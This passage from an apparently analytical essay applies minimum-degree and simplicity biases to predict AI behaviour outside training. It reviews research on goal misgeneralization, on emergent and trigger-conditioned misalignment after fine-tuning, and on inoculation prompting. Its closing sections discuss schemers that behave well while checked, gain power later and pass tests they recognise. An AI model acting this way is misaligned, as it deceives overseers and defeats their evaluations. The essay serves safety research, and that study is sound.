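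Adding irrelevant inputs to the AND task would not distinguish between the two accounts either. If the extra inputs are random bits, the program "search for a 0" no longer fits the training data, because a 0 among the extra bits leaves the label unchanged. The program must specify which positions to search, so leaving out the five constant ones adds no length. Program length and minimum degree would then both predict that the network ignores those five bits.

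A better test (own proposal) would write the irrelevant inputs with other symbols, such as a and b. The rule "search for a 0" would still fit in one line, however many letters surrounded the bits, and the minimum-degree interpolator would ignore the last five bits as before. If the score stayed at 100 per cent as the number of letters grew, the boundary-case explanation would be wrong for this task. If it fell to 50 per cent, Abbe and colleagues would be right.

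### Counting what random networks compute

One can also study a network's inductive bias without training it. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times for networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and recorded the function each draw produced. They took the share of draws that produced a function as its prior probability.

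A function's complexity K was measured by how well Lempel-Ziv data compression shortens the list of its 128 outputs. The probability that a random network computes a given function fell roughly as 2^(-K). The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, which cancels that fall, so a random network is about as likely to compute something simple as something complex, whereas a function picked uniformly at random would almost certainly be complex.

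Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias matters for learning by weakening it. They increased the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 in networks with the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve. They trained networks with each setting on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

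Mingard and colleagues then used an approximate form of Bayes' rule to combine the prior probabilities with the training data and predict how complex the functions learned by gradient descent would be. The predictions captured the main trends.

The committee's ballots allow an exact calculation for the smallest possible network, a single unit that passes the motion if

w1x1 + w2x2 + w3x3 + b > 0

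Suppose the three weights and b are independent draws from the same bell curve with mean 0. The unit then computes majority with probability 1/96 and the rule about voter 3 with probability 1/192. It can't compute the other two interpolators. So two-thirds of the random units that fit the six known ballots reject the motion on (-1, -1, +1), as majority does (own calculation). Majority is more likely because b can be positive or negative, while the rule about voter 3 requires a positive b. Low degree favours accepting the motion, so the two ways of measuring a preference can disagree even on three votes.

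Results for a single unit are weak evidence about deep networks. Mingard and colleagues' experiments don't settle what happens in an unseen region either, because their training inputs were sampled at random and no part of the input space was systematically missing. They also report that other measures of complexity gave similar results, so the experiments weren't suited to distinguishing a preference for compressible functions from a preference for low-degree ones. The parity of all seven inputs would help separate the two, because it has the highest possible degree but is easy to compress. Its 128 outputs, listed in the usual order, consist of only two different blocks of 16 (own example).

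### Effective degree in larger networks

An image classifier has far too many possible inputs for anyone to calculate its polynomial coefficients. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure something more manageable. They take two data points, such as two photographs, and blend one gradually into the other while recording the network's output. They then fit a polynomial to the resulting curve, written as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family with one member T_k for each degree k. If c_k is the coefficient of T_k, the *effective degree* of the curve is

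sum over k of k × |c_k|

They average this over many pairs of data points. A normalised version divides by the sum of the |c_k|, so multiplying all outputs by a constant doesn't change the result. Unlike the degree profile, effective degree lets a large low-degree term outweigh a tiny high-degree one.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with 27 combinations of settings. The correlation between effective degree and the *generalisation gap*, the difference between training and test accuracy, was 0.94. They used the better of the raw and normalised versions of effective degree, but they also reported the best results for the rival measures, all of which did worse.

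They also tracked the effective degree of a small Transformer as it learned division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they do well on new ones. Effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked around the time the network began to generalise, and then fell.

Zhang and colleagues raised a small vision Transformer's test accuracy from 87.8 to 90.8 per cent by penalising effective degree during training. They also applied the penalty while fine-tuning two versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Average accuracy on five sets of images that differ from the training images, such as sketches, rose by 1.3 and 1.6 percentage points.

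These results suggest that a preference for low degree, in this broader sense, often helps networks on realistic data, including data that differ somewhat from the training set. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can fail when a simple feature is easy to exploit but less reliable. Their measure also depended on staying close to real data, since the penalty no longer improved accuracy when they blended random pixels instead of photographs.

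For the same reason, effective degree is a weak guide to what a network does in an unseen region. Suppose we blend the known ballot (+1, -1, +1) into the known ballot (-1, +1, -1), and a network's outputs along the way follow its polynomial. Majority has an effective degree of 1.25 on this path, and the minimum-degree interpolator has 1. But the two functions differ on the paths between only four of the 15 pairs of known ballots, those in which voters 1 and 2 both change their votes (own calculation). Real networks also needn't follow the polynomial between ballots, so two networks can agree on all eight ballots and still have different effective degrees.

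## Predicting behaviour and learned objectives outside training

A network that extrapolates wrongly can still be easy to predict, which is useful in itself. Suppose a quarter of a committee's later ballots are of the two unseen kinds, in equal numbers. Network A follows the minimum-degree interpolator, so under majority rule its only mistake is to pass the motion on (-1, -1, +1), which is one ballot in eight. Network B gets 90 per cent of the unseen ballots right, so it is wrong on one ballot in 40, but its mistakes depend on irrelevant inputs in a way that nobody understands.

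Network A makes five times as many mistakes as network B, but someone who knows how A extrapolates has to check only one ballot in eight by hand to remove them all. With B, the same person has to check one in four, because B could be wrong about any unseen ballot (own example).

To predict a network's output, we need to know about its training and its bias, and to predict that the output will be wrong, we also need to know the intended answer. But an overseer who has never read the standing orders can still work out in advance that A would let voter 3 pass a motion alone, and can ask the committee whether voter 3 should have that power.

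### What a prediction needs

Predicting an output in the unseen region requires knowing which variables stayed constant in training, which features the model uses, and how closely models of that kind follow the minimum-degree bias. A mistake about any of these can give the prediction the wrong sign. Suppose we think that x1 was always +1 in training and that the output always matched x2, so we expect the output to be x2 when x1 is -1. If x1 was occasionally -1, the network may have learned something else from those cases. If it uses x1x2 as a feature instead of x2, or if its leakage is above one half, its output will have the opposite sign from our prediction.

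For a small network trained from scratch, we can find out all of this. For a language model or a game-playing agent, nobody has a full list of what never varied in training, and the features are mostly unknown. The theorems about minimum-degree bias are also limited to supervised learning, where every training input comes with its correct output, and to functions of a few variables.

The comparison below is therefore an analogy. We describe a goal with a few ±1 features, work out the minimum-degree interpolator, and compare it with what researchers observed. A match shows that the toy calculation was a good guide in that case, but not that the system computed anything like a polynomial.

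A *learned objective* is the goal that best describes what a trained system pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system does well at that goal without further tuning, even if nothing inside the system represents that goal. The same behaviour in training can be consistent with several goals. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that its designers didn't intend.

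### A context that never changed

In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

Let m be +1 if monsters are present and -1 if not, and let the output be +1 for "go for shields" and -1 for "go for apples". The intended rule is then m. If monsters are present throughout training, m is a frozen bit, and the minimum-degree interpolator is the constant 1, or "always go for shields" (own calculation). This rule omits the exception the designers intended for a world without monsters, because the training data include no such world.

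Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. It still collected some apples, and its behaviour lay between the two goals. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had enough experience without monsters to behave almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

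The mixed result makes sense because the bit was only nearly frozen. A network that outputs b + w·m and learns by gradient descent fits the common case first. It then takes about twice as long to learn the exception if the exception is half as common (own calculation), so training can easily end before the network learns it.

In a second example, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, its partner was a bot that knew the order. At test time, the researchers replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following it and losing points, although it could see its score. The partner's reliability had never varied in training, so the agent had learned to follow its partner whether or not it was reliable.

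Their third example is less clear. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked dialogues about evaluating expressions such as j + o - 6. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. This fits the unconditional rule "ask before answering". But the number of unknowns was also constant, and dropping that feature gives the rule "ask two questions", which Gopher didn't follow, since it handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. We get the right prediction only if we already know which feature to drop. Gopher's weights also didn't change while it read the examples, so this was not gradient descent.

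In each example, the system lost an exception that its designers wanted. The same bias should make a system unlikely to add exceptions that nobody trained. That would be reassuring, because a system trained to behave well in one context would then behave well in others.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a case where this fails. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to play two characters about equally often. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. They then trained the model on questions labelled A only, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on those labelled B, although the questions were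 identical apart from the label.

The label was frozen during the second stage, so we would expect a network trained from scratch to improve under both labels. But this model had already learned two conditional rules. Let a be +1 for Alice and -1 for Bob, and let l be +1 for label A and -1 for label B. The model answers when a·l is +1 and refuses when it is -1. Reinforcement learning moved a to +1 regardless of the label, and because the model had already learned to use the product a·l, it refused under label B (own calculation).

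So the prediction can be right about a model's features but wrong about its visible behaviour. The collapse on B was predictable from knowledge of Alice and Bob, but not from the rewards alone. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately added the exception and say that natural failures may look different, so their result shows that such a mismatch is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

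### Two goals that always coincide

If two inputs always agree in training, the minimum-degree interpolator is their average, as calculated earlier. If the inputs stand for two goals, the average is 0 whenever the goals conflict, so it doesn't predict which goal the system will follow.

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level, avoiding obstacles and enemies, to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

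The problem of recoding arises again here, because whether we get a clear prediction depends on the features we use to describe the game. The coin and the end of the level look like two coinciding goals, and equal credit would leave an agent undecided between them. We can also describe the game by directions. Let k be +1 if the coin is to the agent's right and -1 if it is to the left, and let an output of +1 mean "move right". In training, k is always +1, so it is a frozen bit, and the minimum-degree interpolator is "always move right" (own calculation).

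A further test favoured the description by directions. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable. Agents reached it 114 times, and each time they went straight through and continued right. The *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps to train the part of the system that chooses actions, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The coin's visibility made no clear difference to those values. The two parts of the system had thus learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

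Success rates can hide this, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper on the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from any pursuit of the coin.

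Langosco and colleagues also tested two goals that differ in appearance rather than position. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it mostly followed colour over shape.

This isn't equal credit. Equal credit depends on the two inputs being interchangeable, and colour and shape aren't interchangeable to a network that sees pixels. Suppose one feature is s times as strong as the other, and gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The stronger feature then gets a share of the credit equal to

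s² / (1 + s²)

A feature that is 10 per cent stronger gets 55 per cent of the credit. If the system acts on the sign of the total, the stronger feature determines the action in every conflict (own calculation). To predict such choices, an overseer would have to measure how strongly the network responds to each feature, and small measurement errors would matter.

Reinforcement learning can also break a tie by itself. Barzdukas and colleagues analyse an idealised learner that mixes several fixed policies and adjusts their shares by gradient ascent on the reward. They prove that if two policies tie for best in the mixture, the one that starts with the larger share extends its lead over the other. For example, suppose two policies with a reward of 1 start with shares of 30 and 20 per cent, and a third with a reward of 0 starts with 50 per cent. When the third has shrunk to 1 per cent, the first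 two have about 82 and 17 per cent (own calculation). The first two policies have the same reward, so in this model we would have to know the starting shares to predict the outcome.

### Bad conduct in one domain

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on bad conduct in a single domain, such as code with hidden security flaws. If we count only the fine-tuning data, the domain is a frozen bit and the output is always "bad". The minimum-degree interpolator is then a constant, so it predicts bad conduct in every domain.

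Jan Betley and colleagues found something like this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. This is called *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical or financial advice. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it with harmless answers expressing odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. That training set contains no bad conduct, so the toy calculation can explain the result only if the model had already associated such tastes with bad conduct.

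Counting only the fine-tuning data is also questionable, because earlier training had taught these models to behave well in many domains. If that training counts as data too, the domain varies across the data, and the only rule that fits both the earlier training outside the domain and the new data inside it is "bad in this domain, good elsewhere". To get the broad prediction, we have to apply minimum degree to the *change* that fine-tuning makes, a version of the rule that no theorem covers. The simplest change that turns good code into bad code is then the one that makes all conduct bad.

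"Bad everywhere" is far too strong as a literal prediction. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the training domain. They measured each shift as the increase in bad behaviour divided by the largest increase possible. For example, a model that misbehaved in 10 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 55 per cent after has a shift of 0.5. The table gives averages over the datasets.

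| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.000 |
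| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The eight models average 0.23 across all behaviours (own calculation), whereas the literal prediction would put 1 in every cell. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so the bad answers seem to have caused the shifts. Part of Ministral's high score may come from lost ability, because it also did worse on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may have occurred because the fine-tuning method left parts of its unusual architecture untouched. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

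The toy calculation is also too coarse, because it treats conduct as a single output that is either good or bad. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that scored identically on the usual short test for emergent misalignment. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Someone who correctly predicted the overall amount of bad conduct could still be wrong about what kind it would be.

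Whether the broad solution is in some sense simpler is a separate question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found general misalignment much easier to reach than a narrow version, by measures of efficiency and stability. If "efficient" means a good fit from a small change to the weights, this resembles random-feature models, where gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest weights. But the finding is evidence about what is easy for particular pretrained models, and we can't translate it into polynomial degree without knowing their features.

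Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate schedule while fine-tuning on risky financial advice. They found no run that fitted the training data equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. They note that all the runs may have ended in the same solution, so the search doesn't rule out a different one.

They also tried to predict which questions would bring out bad answers. A simple statistical predictor, based on the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning, explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in how harmless the answers were afterwards. This gives useful but partial warning, and it required no theory of simplicity.

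### Adding good examples

The toy calculation does better when the training data mix good and bad conduct. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. Let s be +1 for anything to do with fish or the sea and -1 otherwise, and let r be +1 for a recipe and -1 for anything else. In training, s varies but r is frozen at +1. With +1 for good conduct and -1 for bad, two of the rules that fit are

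-s

and

1 - (1 + s)(1 + r)/2

The second rule limits the bad conduct to fish recipes and has degree 2. The first rule has degree 1 and is the minimum-degree interpolator. It predicts bad conduct in any sea-related context and good conduct elsewhere (own calculation).

The results had this pattern, though at low rates. GPT-4o trained with 20 per cent poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It did give some to three sea-themed versions, at rates of 8.7 per cent for a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, 4.3 per cent for making quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4 per cent for choosing guests for a seafood dinner. If the model had followed the rule -s, these rates would have been 100 per cent. The calculation is still valuable to an overseer because it identifies the questions to ask in a safety test.

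Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions and GPT-4.1 to fewer than 2.1 per cent. When the researchers asked for the answer inside a code template, the rates rose to 25.0 and 43.3 per cent. In this training set, answers took the form of code when the task was to write a program, and only then. The template used the form without the task, and this was often enough to trigger misaligned answers.

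The amount of bad data is therefore, on its own, a poor predictor of behaviour outside training. Behaviour on the standard questions depended most on whether the training data included good conduct in ordinary conversation. Further training on 10,000 good conversations didn't fully solve the problem. Models that had learned to write insecure code could then pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the code data.

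### A constant that the model understands

*Inoculation prompting* adds the same instruction to every training example and removes it at test time. The instruction is a frozen bit, so under the simple rule it should make no difference. Tan and colleagues found that this was roughly true when the constant was a meaningless token, since models fine-tuned on insecure code still became broadly misaligned. But when the constant was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the broad misalignment nearly disappeared at test time.

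Neither constant varies in the raw text, but they differ in how the model already used them. The table applies minimum degree to the change that fine-tuning makes (own calculation).

| Constant in training | Conduct with it before fine-tuning | Lowest-degree change that fits | Conduct predicted without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| meaningless token | good | make all conduct bad | bad |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | bad | none | good |

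Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation. An instruction that already produces the trait makes the training examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

The table is oversimplified, however. The models kept writing insecure code after the instruction was removed, so fine-tuning had changed something. The instruction seems to have accounted for the general malice in the examples but not for the specific habit, which the models still had to learn.

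Other prompts can also bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions similar in form to the training instruction could trigger it, even when they had the opposite meaning. A prompt's meaning is therefore not enough to predict its effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) proposes comparing the network's internal states under different prompts instead. The problem matters outside the laboratory because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models. Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misalignment in training setups closer to Anthropic's, but still some.

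### When behaviour changes the training data

In supervised learning, the network's behaviour doesn't change the training support, but in reinforcement learning an agent's actions affect which situations it encounters, so a variable can be constant at one stage of training and vary later.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward by cutting down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first the agent was so bad at cutting that there were usually ten trees. Because trees were effectively always plentiful, cutting faster was always better. Once the agent became good at cutting, it cut down all the trees in most environments and earned almost nothing for a long time. It then learned to leave trees standing when few remained.

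A prediction that the agent would "always cut" would have correctly anticipated the collapse but not the final policy. Whether the agent corrects its mistake depends on whether the environment can recover. When the researchers set the lowest regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees to extinction and had nothing left to learn from.

Designers can also vary a feature that training would otherwise hold constant. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin. In a large environment, though, situations in which two goals lead to different behaviour may be much rarer. If they make up one training situation in a thousand, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average score by at most a thousandth of the possible range (own calculation), and training may never correct so small a loss.

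*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training method that tries to minimize an agent's largest expected *regret*, the gap between its score in a situation and the best possible score. A rare situation then counts as much as a common one. The paper proves that an ideal version of the method is robust against goal misgeneralization, while ideal training on average reward is not. Existing versions do better than ordinary training but still sometimes fail. They also can't help with situations that the training environments can't produce.

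### Counting possible goals

A more serious and long-disputed possibility is that training produces a *schemer*, an AI system that performs well in training because doing so will help it gain power later. Joe Carlsmith writes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on a *counting argument*. The argument is that very many goals would give a system this reason to perform well, so almost all the systems that training might select would be schemers. He is less persuaded by the argument that training would favour schemers because their goals are simple, partly because the benefits of that simplicity seem small to him.

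Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this reasoning. They trace it to the premise that schemers can have a wide variety of goals while non-schemers must have benign motives. The general form of the argument, given in the post *counting arguments in ai safety*, is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

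Counting the rules that fit the training data gives a probability only if we know how much weight each rule has. Suppose a system behaves well in training, where three features of the context are frozen. The features have eight possible combinations, and training covers one. This leaves 128 good-or-bad rules that agree with the training data, only one of which is "behave well always". If all 128 are equally likely, the system has a 50 per cent chance of behaving badly in any particular new context. Minimum degree puts all the weight on "behave well always", so the system behaves well in every new context (own calculation).

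Weighting every possibility equally is hard to defend here. The no-free-lunch theorems assume equal weights, and networks trained from scratch clearly don't follow them. Some people who take scheming seriously have agreed that this makes a strict counting argument weak. They keep a looser version, which treats the variety of possible schemers as some evidence for scheming and weighs it against what we know about training.

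Critics of the looser version point out that far more functions fit a training set and fail on new data than fit it and succeed. The same reasoning would therefore lead us to expect networks to fail on new data, which they usually don't. One reply is that researchers spent decades finding methods that avoid such failures, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. The comparison does show that such counts can be badly misleading about networks. But networks' success is mostly on new inputs of familiar kinds, where mistakes would have shown up during development, so it is weaker evidence about contexts that training never covered.

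The number of goals also depends on the language used to list them. "Make paperclips" and "make staples" are two goals in one vocabulary and a single goal, "make office supplies", in another. Appeals to simplicity have the same weakness, because how simple a goal is also depends on the language used to describe it.

Minimum degree gives two different answers about schemers, depending on how we describe the system. Suppose a system has only acted while people could check its work. If we describe systems by their conduct, an honest one always behaves well, while a schemer behaves well only when people can check. The schemer's rule includes an exception that nobody trained, so minimum degree predicts honesty.

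Suppose we describe the system by its goals, with h the action that people want and g the action that best serves some other long-term goal. As long as people are checking, a schemer's best move is to do what they want, so g and h are equal throughout training. Because the two goals coincide there, minimum degree does not predict which one the system will follow when they conflict (own argument).

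Which description fits depends on whether the system has already learned a feature like g, as the model with Alice and Bob had already learned its two characters. This is an empirical question that neither counting goals nor a general preference for simplicity can answer. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues could distinguish two descriptions of the agent by letting it run through a wall. A similar test for scheming would be harder to trust, because a schemer that recognised the test would have a reason to pass it, and Barzdukas and colleagues point to extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use.
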